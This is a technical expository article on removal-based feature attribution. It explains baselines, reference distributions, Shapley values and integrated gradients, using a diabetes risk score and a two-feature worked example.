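# What removing a feature means: baselines, reference distributions and off-manifold inputs

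## Why a trained model cannot be given fewer inputs

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. A feature is one entry in the input, such as a patient's age, a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence. Many attribution methods run the model with a feature present and again with it absent, then record how much the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 methods that work this way, including SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used.

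Most trained models cannot take an input with a feature missing, so for the second run each method puts something in the feature's place. Any such replacement is usually called "removal." The choice of replacement affects the score, often decisively.

### A blood test and a question about it

QDiabetes-2018 is a set of equations that estimate a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within ten years. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland (2017), in *Development and validation of QDiabetes-2018 risk prediction algorithm to estimate future risk*, fitted them to the records of about 8.2 million patients in England. Model A uses information a doctor has before any blood test: age, ethnicity, body mass index, smoking, family history, illnesses and prescriptions. Model B adds fasting blood glucose, the blood sugar level after hours without food. A doctor is meant to run model A first, order a test if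 the risk looks high, and then refine the estimate with the result.

One of their worked examples is a 40-year-old white woman with a body mass index of 30, polycystic ovary syndrome, schizophrenia, past gestational diabetes (diabetes during pregnancy) and a family history of diabetes. Her estimated risk is 26.5% without a blood test and 67.7% with a fasting glucose of 6.2 mmol/L.

Suppose her doctor asks how much the glucose reading contributed to the 67.7%. The doctor cannot find out by deleting the reading and running model B again, because model B is a formula with a glucose term and gives no result without a value for it. Martinez-Millana, Argente-Pla and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Type 2 Diabetes Risk Scores into Clinical Practice*, had this problem when they tried established diabetes scores on hospital records in Valencia. They could not use the equation if one variable was missing,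 so they filled the gaps with estimates from a Bayesian network, a model of how the variables depend on one another.

Bigger models also need a value for every input. A neural network multiplies each input by learned weights, so each input must be a number. A decision tree that splits on glucose has to send the patient down one branch or the other. Some software accepts a blank, but only by substituting something for it, such as a special code or a default branch.

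### Every substitute is a claim about the patient

So the doctor needs a value to replace the 6.2. Zero won't work, because a blood sugar of zero would be fatal. Mean fasting glucose among the patients with a recorded value was 5.0 mmol/L, with a standard deviation of 0.6, but entering 5.0 would claim that this woman has the blood sugar of a typical patient, which is doubtful given her history. The doctor could instead enter 5.5, where the British guidelines' high-risk band begins. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland give the result for that value as 13.7%, so on this comparison the reading of 6.2 accounts for 54 percentage points. That shows how much worse 6.2 is than 5.5, which may not be what the doctor was asking. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley-based explanations, observes that tabular data (data in rows and columns, like these records) rarely offers a neutral reference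 point.

A code for "not measured" isn't neutral either. Doctors tend to measure what they suspect is abnormal, so a missing value can itself be informative, as *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* points out. Only 14.5% of the patients behind QDiabetes-2018 had a fasting glucose on file, and a patient marked "not measured" may well be one whose doctor saw no reason to test.

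That leaves model A, a version of the score that never had the glucose reading, which seems to be what the doctor wants. The difference is now 67.7 − 26.5 = 41.2 points. But model A is a different model. When Hippisley-Cox and Coupland left glucose out, the weights on everything else shifted. Among women, the hazard ratio for gestational diabetes (the factor by which it multiplies the rate of new diabetes, other things equal) is 4.59 in model A and 2.91 in model B. For treated hypertension it is 1.55 in model A and 1.33 in model B, but for learning disability it is lower in model A, at 1.32 against 1.57. Presumably gestational diabetes carries more weight in model A because it supplies some of the information that glucose supplies in model B. Whatever the reason, the 41.2 points combine the effect of the reading with the effect of reweighting the rest of the record. Covert and colleagues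 make the same objection to separately trained models in general, because such models' predictions for a subset of the features do not come from the model being explained.

This woman's glucose of 5.5 is nearly one standard deviation above average, yet learning it cuts her estimated risk from 26.5% to 13.7%. The reading is higher than the typical patient's but apparently lower than a doctor would expect given her history, so even the sign of its contribution can depend on what it is compared with.

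Medical statisticians have dealt with missing values for decades. *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model* (Sun, McCoy and colleagues, 2024), for example, proposes submodels with corrected coefficients for use when a risk factor is missing at the time of calculation. These submodels are meant to give a usable prediction for a patient whose value nobody has. The doctor in this story has the woman's glucose value and wants to know how it affected the result of one particular equation. Estimating the glucose from the rest of her record would clearly help with prediction if the value were missing, but people have long disputed whether such an estimate helps explain the effect of a known value.

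Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes sense only once someone has specified what the feature should have been instead. This holds even for a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the features. The credit that seems natural for feature $i$ is its weight times its value, $\beta_i x_i$, which implicitly compares the feature's value with $x_i = 0$, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*.

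### Some terms

The model is a function $f$, and its input is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, with $d$ features. An attribution assigns a score $\phi_i$ to each feature $i$. A *local* explanation concerns one prediction, such as this woman's 67.7%. A *global* explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, such as which measurements matter most to the model's score across all of a health service's patients. The problem of absence arises for both kinds.

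The *data distribution* describes how often each combination of feature values occurs in the population from which the training data came. It covers not only the separate spreads of height and weight, for example, but also the tendency of tall people to be heavy.

An *off-manifold* input lies where the data distribution has little or no probability. The term comes from picturing real data as lying close to a curved surface, or manifold, inside a much larger space of possible inputs. An input can be off-manifold because a single value is extreme. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland excluded everyone with a fasting glucose of 7 mmol/L or more, so a reading of 9 lies outside their data, although the model can still calculate a risk from it. An input can also be off-manifold because it combines ordinary values that never occur together. Substitution can easily create such combinations. For example, replacing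 one patient's weight with another's may produce a very tall man who weighs 45 kilograms.

The last piece of notation is the *value function*, $v(S)$, which is the model's output, or its average output, when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The doctor is asking about the difference between $v$ of all the features and $v$ of all the features except glucose. The notation and the most popular rule for turning $v$ into scores both come from game theory.

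### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to evaluate a player's prospects in a game with several players. In *Shapley Value*, Hart (2008) mentions economic and political models among the value's applications. An example with a small harvest shows how it works.

Anna can harvest 60 euros' worth of a crop alone, Ben can harvest 20 alone, and together they can harvest 100. If neither works, they harvest nothing. In the notation above, $v(\varnothing) = 0$, $v(\{A\}) = 60$, $v(\{B\}) = 20$ and $v(\{A,B\}) = 100$. How should they split the 100 euros?

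What Anna adds depends on when she arrives. If she comes first, she takes the total from 0 to 60. If Ben is already there, she takes it from 20 to 100, which is 80. The Shapley value treats both orders as equally likely and averages, so Anna gets 70. Ben adds 20 if he comes first and 40 if he comes second, so he gets 30. For any number $d$ of players, with $D$ the set of all of them, the formula is

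$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The bracket is what player $i$ adds on joining the group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. In the harvest $d = 2$, and for Anna the sum has two terms, one for the empty group and one for the group that consists of Ben. Both fractions equal ½:

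$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(60 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 20) = 70.$$

The shares always add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$, here 100. Much of the rule's appeal is that it is the only way to divide the total that satisfies a short list of postulates, including symmetry (players with interchangeable roles get equal shares) and additivity (a player's shares in two separate games sum to the player's share in the combined game).

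All of this takes $v$ as given. In the harvest example, we can find $v(\{A\})$ by sending Ben home and weighing the crop. Finding $v$ is not always so easy, even in game theory. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined $v(S)$ as what a group can win for certain, whatever the other players do. He warned that this figure can be too pessimistic when the others could hurt the group only by doing themselves great harm. So he too had to decide what to assume about the players outside the group. Still, a player can actually be outside a group. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) contrasts such players with the features of a machine-learning model, for which it is much less clear what being "out" would mean.

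The model alone determines $v(S)$ only when every feature is present, where $v(D)$ must equal $f(x)$. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 possible sets $S$, and the other 1,048,575 values depend on the removal procedure the analyst picks. The uniqueness result holds for each resulting $v$ separately, so it does not help the analyst choose among them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, describes the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

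### The running example

A very small model is enough to show how much room this leaves. It has two features and ignores one of them:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1.$$

Each feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. The input to explain is $(1, 1)$, for which the output is 1. Janzing and colleagues used the same function with two features that are each 0 or 1 and always equal. With normal features, the dependence can be strong without being perfect.

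For example, $x_1$ could be fasting glucose and $x_2$ another blood measurement that tends to rise with it, both in standard deviations from the mean. On the QDiabetes figures, $x_1 = 1$ would be a reading of 5.6 mmol/L. The correlation of 0.8 is invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

With two features there are four sets $S$. If neither feature is known, the best estimate of the output is its population average, which is the average of $x_1$, or 0. If feature 1 is known, the output is 1 whether or not feature 2 is also known, because the function doesn't use feature 2.

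The remaining set contains only feature 2, so $x_2 = 1$ is known and $x_1$ needs replacement values. The output equals whichever value replaces $x_1$. Drawing the values from the whole population, regardless of $x_2$, breaks the correlation and gives an average output of 0. The alternative is to draw them only from cases in which $x_2 = 1$. We can write $X_1 = 0.8\,X_2 + 0.6\,Z$, where $Z$ is standard normal noise independent of $X_2$. (This gives the correct variance, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and the correct correlation.) Setting $X_2$ to 1 leaves $0.8 + 0.6\,Z$, and the noise averages to zero, so the average output is 0.8.

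| Known features $S$ | $v(S)$, correlation broken | $v(S)$, correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| features 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |

Breaking the correlation also produces some strange inputs. Under this distribution, the point $(2, 2)$ is only mildly unusual, but $(2, -2)$ has a probability density more than 50 million times lower, even though $-2$ is no rarer than $2$ on its own. This does no harm here because $f$ ignores $x_2$ and behaves the same everywhere, which is true of few real models.

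The two columns differ in only one entry, although they use the same model, input and population, and both averages are computed correctly. That entry is 0 in one column because the function doesn't use feature 2, and 0.8 in the other because feature 2 carries information about the feature the function does use. Much of what follows, and much of the published disagreement over Shapley values, stems from this difference.

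## Three choices that define a removal-based explanation

The doctor who replaced a glucose reading of 6.2 with 5.5 made three choices: to use 5.5 as the substitute, to track the predicted risk, and to measure the reading's contribution with a single subtraction. Covert and colleagues likewise describe each of the 26 methods they cover by how it removes features, which model behaviour it then measures, and how it summarises the results. Any way of removing features can be combined with any behaviour and any summary.

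The table below covers ten of the methods. LIME has two rows because it removes features differently in images and in tabular data. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a shorter account of the same work, lists all 26. "Loss" measures how wrong a prediction is.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zeros | prediction | remove one feature at a time |
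| LIME (images) | fixed baseline, such as grey | prediction | weights of a fitted additive model |
| LIME (tabular) | random draws that avoid the original value | prediction | weights of a fitted additive model |
| KernelSHAP | marginal | prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | conditional | loss over the dataset | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | marginal | loss over the dataset | remove one feature at a time |
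| Leave-one-covariate-out | a model retrained without the feature | loss over the dataset | remove one feature at a time |
| Meaningful Perturbations | blurring | prediction | small region whose removal lowers the prediction |
| FIDO-CA | infilling | prediction | small region that keeps the prediction high |
| L2X | surrogate | gap between partial and full output | fixed number of features that keeps the gap small |
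| INVASE | zeros, in a model trained with features missing | expected loss for one input | small set that predicts the label well |

A permutation test removes a feature by shuffling its values among the cases, while leave-one-covariate-out retrains the model without it. The other two choices are the same for both methods. The last four methods return a set of features instead of a score for each one.

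The choice of which model behaviour to explain can reverse the sign of a feature's score. Suppose a high glucose reading raises a woman's predicted risk of diabetes, but she never develops it. A method that measures the prediction gives the reading a positive score, while one that measures how correct the prediction was gives it a negative score, because the model would have been less wrong without the reading.

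### What counts as removing a feature

Covert and colleagues define a *subset function* as a function $F(x, S)$ that takes an input $x$ and a set of features $S$ and depends only on the values of the features in $S$, so $F(x, S) = F(x', S)$ whenever $x$ and $x'$ agree on those features. A *subset extension* of a model $f$ is a subset function that equals the model when $S$ is the full feature set $D$, so $F(x, D) = f(x)$. For methods that explain a single prediction, $F(x, S)$ is the value function $v(S)$.

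Meaningful Perturbations "removes" part of a photograph by blurring it, which does not meet this definition. A blurred mountain still looks like a mountain, so the model can give different outputs for two photographs that differ only in the blurred region.

LIME's procedure for tabular data fails too. When LIME removes a categorical feature, it draws a replacement from the values the feature did not have. A yes-or-no feature such as smoking has only one such value. If two patients differ only in whether they smoke, removing that feature should make them indistinguishable, but LIME turns the smoker into a non-smoker and the non-smoker into a smoker, so their outputs swap. The method therefore measures the effect of switching the answer, which may be worth knowing but isn't the effect of leaving it unknown. For continuous features, LIME by default sorts the values into bins and draws the replacement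 from a different bin, which causes the same problem.

The definition is easy to satisfy, though. A function that returned 7 whenever any feature was missing would satisfy it, and so would one that switched to a different model, as with the doctor's model A.

### The argument for conditional removal

Covert and colleagues therefore also propose reading $F(x, S)$ as an estimate, based only on the features in $S$, of the label $Y$ that the model is meant to predict. Most models already estimate something about $Y$. A classifier estimates the probability of each class, and a regression model usually estimates an average.

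On that reading the estimates have to fit together. Suppose a model puts the risk for women with a certain history at 60% if their glucose is high and 10% if it isn't, and 30% of these women have high glucose. Anyone who accepts those figures must put the risk for such a woman with unknown glucose at 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25%. Any other answer contradicts the model or the population figures. The general version is

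$$F(x, S) = \mathbb{E}_{q(X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S)}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of removed features and $q$ is the assumed distribution of inputs. Covert and colleagues prove that, for any given $q$, this is the only subset extension that respects Bayes' rule and the additivity of probabilities. If $q$ is the real data distribution, the formula is conditional removal.

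They conclude that conditional removal is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This is stronger than what they prove, because the axioms don't fix $q$. By their own classification, a fixed baseline is consistent with a distribution in which every case has the baseline values, and drawing each feature independently is consistent with a distribution in which the features are independent. The axioms do exclude methods that no $q$ fits, such as the version of TreeSHAP that follows both branches wherever a decision tree splits on a removed feature and weights them by how often the data take each. But the decision to use the real distribution rules out most of the alternatives.

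In the running example, the "correlation broken" column is consistent with Bayes' rule for a population in which the two measurements are unrelated. It doesn't match the data because the measurements are related in the actual population.

### Does an explanation have to predict the label?

The argument also assumes that $F(x, S)$ is a prediction of $Y$, which someone debugging the model may not want. In the running example, breaking the correlation gives $v(\{2\}) = 0$. This value is wrong as a prediction for people with $x_2 = 1$, since the model's average output for them is 0.8, but it is exactly the average output when someone holds $x_2$ at 1 and feeds in random values of $x_1$. Read as that average, it is not a prediction about anyone, so the probability axioms do not constrain it.

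The premise that the function estimates a label also fits poorly with the rest of the framework. Covert and colleagues say that removal can explain virtually any function, including a hidden layer of a neural network or a function from outside machine learning, and many of these don't estimate a label. One possible repair is to treat the function's own output as the quantity to predict. Conditional removal then gives the prediction of $f(X)$ from the known features that has the smallest expected squared error. This works for any function with a numerical output, but it justifies conditional removal only if an explanation should predict the output from partial information, which is the point in dispute.

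Covert and colleagues offer a further reason to prefer conditional removal, which is that it gives every method in the framework an interpretation in terms of information. For example, if the model is the best possible classifier and the behaviour is its cross-entropy loss over the dataset (a standard loss for predicted probabilities), then

$$v(S) = I(Y; X_S) + c,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much the features in $S$ reveal about the label, and $c$ is a constant. This is elegant, but it has a cost. For a model that is already optimal, the right-hand side depends only on the data. The explanation has become a description of how the features relate to the label, and every other optimal model would get the same one. A scientist looking for genes linked to a disease would be happy with that, but an engineer who wants to know why this particular model misbehaves might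 not be.

Covert and colleagues acknowledge that conditional removal can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. They consider this useful for detecting hidden bias but potentially confusing in other cases, and they say other kinds of removal may be preferable for users who care about how the model calculates its predictions. So the consistency argument supports conditional removal for questions about what the features reveal, but it doesn't settle which kind of removal to use for questions about the model's mechanism.

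### Taking one feature out, or putting one in

Even after settling on conditional removal, the analyst still has to pick a summary. With the "correlation kept" values from the running example, removing one feature at a time from the full set gives

$$\phi_1 = 1 - 0.8 = 0.2, \qquad \phi_2 = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

Including one feature at a time, starting from nothing, gives

$$\phi_1 = 1 - 0 = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.8 - 0 = 0.8.$$

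So the scores are (0.2, 0) or (1, 0.8), for the same model, input, removal and behaviour. The model uses only feature 1, yet feature 1 scores just 0.2 in the first calculation because most of its value can be inferred from feature 2. In the second calculation, both features get credit for the same information. The scores total 0.2 and 1.8, although the output to be divided is 1. The Shapley value, which here averages the two calculations, gives scores that add up to 1.

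Both calculations give (1, 0) when the correlation is broken, so for this model the choice of summary matters only because of the choice of removal.

Removing one feature at a time can produce even more misleading scores. At the input (0.8, 1), feature 1 has exactly the value we would predict from feature 2, so both scores are zero although the output is 0.8. The analyst can avoid this particular problem by measuring a different behaviour, the squared gap between partial and full output, averaged over the whole population. Removing feature 1 raises this average from 0 to 0.36, which is the part of feature 1's variance that feature 2 can't account for.

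*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a larger simulation. The model was fitted to four normally distributed features, one of which had no effect on the target. With feature correlations of 0.9 and conditional removal, including one feature at a time gave all four equally high scores, even the one with no effect. Removing one at a time gave all four small scores, because the other three could stand in for the missing one.

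LIME's summary looks different from these, but Covert and colleagues show how closely it is related. LIME looks for numbers $b_0, \dots, b_d$ that make

$$\sum_{S \subseteq D} \pi(S)\Bigl(b_0 + \sum_{i \in S} b_i - v(S)\Bigr)^2$$

as small as possible, usually with an added penalty that favours short explanations. The weights $\pi(S)$ determine which sets the fit has to get right. Without the penalty, putting weight only on sets that lack at most one feature reproduces the remove-one scores, and putting it only on sets with at most one feature reproduces the include-one scores. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that averages a feature's contribution over all sets instead of all orders. A formula that favours very small and very large sets gives the Shapley value itself. What looks like a technical setting in LIME is therefore a choice between different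 definitions of a contribution.

### Mill's method of difference

Taking something away to see what changes is much older than machine learning. John Stuart Mill's *method of difference* compares two situations that are identical except in one respect. If an effect occurs in only one of them, that difference is the cause or part of it. Psychologists call the imagined version a *subtractive counterfactual*. For example, someone who hears of a fatal crash might think it wouldn't have happened if the driver hadn't stopped for petrol. Covert and colleagues describe removal-based explanation as an application of the same idea, and suggest that this is why so many researchers arrived at it, often without referring to psychology.

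The analogy works well in one respect, since an analyst can rerun a model with everything else held fixed, which Mill's investigators could seldom do with the world. But the causes found this way are causes of the model's output, not necessarily of the patient's diabetes.

The method also has trouble with back-up causes. If either of two fires would have burned down a house, removing just one changes nothing, so neither seems responsible. Correlated features behave much like this under conditional removal, which is why feature 1 scored only 0.2.

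Covert and colleagues also use psychology to help choose a substitute. In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky described a "downhill rule": when people mentally undo a bad outcome, they tend to replace a surprising part of the story with a more ordinary one. Conditional removal also favours plausible alternatives, and Covert and colleagues take this resemblance as support for it. The support is fairly weak, because Kahneman and Tversky were studying people's biases, and a habit of thought isn't necessarily a good standard for an explanation. Replacing an unusual value with the population average also seems to follow the rule. Covert and colleagues call their review of the psychology far from comprehensive.

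### Eighty combinations

The 26 methods leave most combinations of removal and summary unused. Covert and colleagues tried some of these combinations in a comparison of 80 methods, 68 of them new. For removal, they used default values, draws from a uniform distribution, independent draws from each feature's own distribution, marginal removal, and a surrogate that approximates conditional removal. They combined each of these with five summaries: remove-one, include-one, Shapley, Banzhaf, and the average output over random sets that contain the feature.

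Covert and colleagues ran the comparison on three datasets, with a different model behaviour for each. For the census data, the behaviour was the model's prediction, from 12 features, of whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Twelve features are few enough to train a separate model for every possible set, so they did that too and treated the results as the best available stand-in for exact conditional removal. Across 256 people, the surrogate came closest to the separate models on average, though it made more large errors on individual cases. Default values and uniform draws were usually far off. Marginal removal and independent draws gave almost identical explanations, which suggests that the dependence between features was weak or that the model didn't learn it. The census data are therefore not a demanding test of how removal methods behave when features are strongly correlated.

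The second dataset was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the behaviour being explained was the model's loss on each image. Here the methods differed much more. Removing one pixel at a time with the surrogate produced mostly noise, presumably because a missing pixel can be inferred from its neighbours. Covert and colleagues then scored the explanations with deletion tests on 100 digits, removing the top-ranked pixels first and recording how far the loss rose, with higher scores being better. In each test, the Shapley values that used the same removal method as the test scored higher. When the test replaced pixels with zeros, Shapley values based on zeros scored 10.3 and those based on the surrogate 4.4. When the test used the surrogate, the scores were 0.5 and 3.2.

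For the third dataset, Covert and colleagues used the activity of 100 randomly chosen genes in 510 breast cancer patients. Their model predicted the tumour's subtype, and they measured loss over the dataset. Most of the methods ranked the gene ESR1 first. To compare the rest of the rankings, they trained new models on each method's top gene, its top two, and so on up to 20. The surrogate combined with Shapley values, which is roughly SAGE, picked the genes that gave the lowest average loss.

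These results are good evidence that a surrogate can approximate conditional removal, but weaker evidence that conditional removal makes better explanations. On the census data, success meant agreement with a stand-in for conditional removal. On the gene data, it meant finding genes that carry information about the label, which is what conditional removal is designed to measure. Because each behaviour had its own dataset and model, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the behaviour from that of the data.

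### Other ways to classify the methods

Lundberg and Lee had already proposed a unifying class in 2017, in the paper that introduced SHAP. Their *additive feature attribution methods* all produce an explanation of the form

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. This groups methods by the form of the explanation, while Covert and colleagues group them by how they produce it, and the two classes only partly overlap. LIME and SHAP belong to both. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the inputs, is additive but isn't one of the 26. L2X and Meaningful Perturbations are among the 26 but return a set of features, so they aren't additive.

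Later frameworks divide up the choices differently. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats attributions as expectations and recovers conditional removal and independent draws by changing the probability measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses five choices (value function, reference, path, perturbation distribution and conservation rule) where Covert and colleagues use three. The extra choices accommodate methods that add up gradients along a path or propagate a score through a network.

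Fumagalli and colleagues start from functional ANOVA, a statistical technique that splits a function into a constant, an effect for each variable alone, and interactions between variables. They allow three kinds of removal (baseline, marginal and conditional) and three behaviours (the prediction, the variance of the output and the loss). For the summary, they first work out what each set of features adds beyond its smaller subsets. In the running example with the correlation kept, feature 1 adds 1 on its own, feature 2 adds 0.8, and the pair adds

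$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing) = 1 - 1 - 0.8 + 0 = -0.8.$$

The two sets of scores differ because of how they handle the −0.8. Include-one scores, which Fumagalli and colleagues call *pure* effects, leave it out. Remove-one scores, or *full* effects, add all of it to each feature's score, which turns (1, 0.8) into (0.2, 0). The Shapley value, a *partial* effect, adds half of it to each. But $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ contains no interaction, so the −0.8 comes entirely from the correlation. Under conditional removal, an "interaction" between two features may mean only that they carry the same information.

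Real interactions can also make the summaries disagree. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable." The word "but" had a negative pure effect, because on its own it made the text look less favourable, and a positive full effect, because in the full sentence it helped to cancel out "bad."

Fumagalli and colleagues' framework is narrower in some respects than that of Covert and colleagues. It doesn't fully cover LIME, because LIME can weight altered inputs by their distance from the original, but it adds scores for groups of features and for interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues also point out that SAGE uses conditional removal in theory and marginal removal in practice, so a table like the one above may not describe how a method's software removes features.

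Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (*GRANITE*, 2026) keep essentially the same three choices and use them to look for explanations that agree. They regard local and global explanations as answers to different questions, so they attribute disagreement only to the removal and the summary. Their algorithm divides the input space into regions where two chosen methods give similar scores. In one example, the model includes the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and is unrelated to $x_1$. Over the whole population, the pure effect of $x_1$ is zero because the two cases cancel, while its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. In the region where $x_2 = 1$, both effects are $3x_1$.

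We can apply the same idea to the running example by taking only the cases with $x_2$ very close to 1. Feature 2 hardly varies within that group, so keeping or breaking the correlation makes no difference. The average of $x_1$ there is 0.8, so feature 1 scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and feature 2 scores 0, whether the analyst removes features one at a time or includes them. All the methods now agree on (0.2, 0), but these scores explain why the output is 1 when similar cases average 0.8, rather than why it is 1 when the population average is 0.

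## Replacing features with a fixed baseline

The simplest way to remove a feature is to overwrite it with a value picked in advance, as the doctor did when replacing a glucose reading of 6.2 with 5.5. A baseline supplies such a value for every feature. With a baseline $b = (b_1, \dots, b_d)$, the value function is

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}),$$

the model's output for an input that keeps the features in $S$ and takes the others from $b$. This costs one run of the model per set and requires no knowledge of the data distribution.

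Much of the research on choosing baselines concerns integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method moves all the features from their baseline to actual values together, instead of switching them one at a time.

### Where the baseline enters integrated gradients

The gradient of a model's output measures how fast the output changes when each feature changes slightly. The gradient at the input can be misleading because a network's output often levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature seems not to matter, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

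Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The model runs on the baseline at $\alpha = 0$, on the actual input at $\alpha = 1$, and on a blend of the two in between. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by $x - b = 2$ gives the feature a score of 1, equal to the whole change in the output.

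The scores always account for the whole change, a property called *completeness*:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(b).$$

This holds for any baseline, so it can't help anyone choose one. But the choice affects both the total on the right-hand side and how the method divides it.

### No credit for matching the baseline

Because of the factor $(x_i - b_i)$, a feature that equals its baseline value gets a score of exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on it. Shapley values computed with a fixed baseline also give such a feature a score of zero. When $x_i = b_i$, adding feature $i$ to a set $S$ doesn't change the input, so $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$.

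The usual baseline for photographs is a black image, so black pixels get an attribution score of zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, in which the black parts of the whale are not highlighted. It also gives the example of a patient with a fatal blood sugar of zero. With an all-zero baseline, that reading gets a score of zero, even if the model correctly predicts grave danger because of it.

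A baseline of zero causes a different problem for patients with ordinary readings. If the model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, a normal reading of 5.0 would get a large negative score for risk, because the model predicts much less risk at 5.0 than at zero, a level no living patient has.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that the inventors of integrated gradients knew about this behavior, and that it follows from the purpose of a baseline, since a method shouldn't give credit to absent features. But the whale's black pixels are present in the image. A baseline value has to be a legitimate input, so the same number can stand for a missing feature or a real measurement, and the method can't distinguish the two.

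Attributions computed from a zero baseline also depend on how the data are recorded. Suppose two models make identical predictions, but one takes glucose in mmol/L and the other takes its difference from 5.0. Zero is a fatal reading in the first model and an average one in the second. If both models are linear with weight $\beta$, a reading of 6.2 receives an attribution of $6.2\beta$ in the first and $1.2\beta$ in the second. The attributions agree only if the baseline shifts with the data, as a mean would.

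Kindermans and colleagues drew attention to this sensitivity to constant shifts in the input. According to *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025), they found the zero baseline unreliable and concluded that the choice of baseline has to suit the task and the field. The arithmetic above doesn't depend on any experiment. Anyone who uses zero by default is relying on a decision somebody else made when preparing the data.

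### Six candidates

The table shows what six common baselines do to one pixel in an invented example. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The pixel has a brightness of 0.2 and sits in a large patch of the same brightness. The average brightness in the dataset is 0.45.

| Baseline | Replacement | Input minus baseline | Assumption about absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.2 | an absent pixel is black |
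| Mean | 0.45 | −0.25 | an absent pixel is average |
| Blur | 0.2 | 0 | absence is a loss of fine detail |
| Maximum distance | 1 | −0.8 | an absent pixel is as different as possible |
| Uniform noise | anything from 0 to 1 | −0.8 to 0.2 | all values are equally likely |
| Gaussian noise | probably near 0.2 | probably near 0 | an absent pixel is close to its actual value |

Zero has an intuitive meaning in photographs, where black can stand for the absence of light, but it often has none in tables. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a feature that uses the codes 0, 1, 2 and 3 for four categories, where zero means the first category.

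Switching the baseline from black to the mean makes the method miss average values instead of black ones. For photographs, researchers often use the mean of each colour channel, which produces an image of one flat colour, and the method then can't assign importance to anything of that colour. In tables, the mean may not match any real person. For example, if smoking is coded as 0 or 1 and 30% of patients smoke, the baseline value is 0.3.

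Blurring has the advantage of giving every image a baseline with roughly its own colours. But a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when blurred, as in the table, so it gets little or no credit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes this as a bias towards high-frequency information, meaning edges and fine texture. If a model recognises a lake by its large expanse of even blue, the explanation would highlight the shoreline instead.

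The maximum-distance baseline replaces each value with whichever end of the permitted range is further away. The replacement always differs from the original value by at least half the range, so no feature is missed because it matches the baseline. For a photograph, however, the result is a crude negative, white where the original was dark and black where it was light. The negative contains a lot of information about the original, so it is a poor stand-in for missing information. For tabular data, Haug and colleagues point out that the baseline may be an outlier.

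Uniform noise contains no information about the original image, but some input pixels will match it by chance and receive no credit, which leaves random specks in the explanation. Averaging the explanations over many noise images removes the specks. Each noise image is still unrealistic because its neighbouring pixels are unrelated, while those in a real photograph tend to be similar.

Gaussian noise centred on the input has a more serious defect, which averaging makes worse. The most likely replacement for each pixel is its own value. In the running example, feature 1 gets a score of 1 minus a random number centred on 1, which averages to zero over many draws. The same happens to every feature of every linear model, because the baseline's average output equals the output being explained, so under completeness there is no difference to divide among the features. For a curved function the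 average need not be zero, but it reflects the function's curvature around the input.

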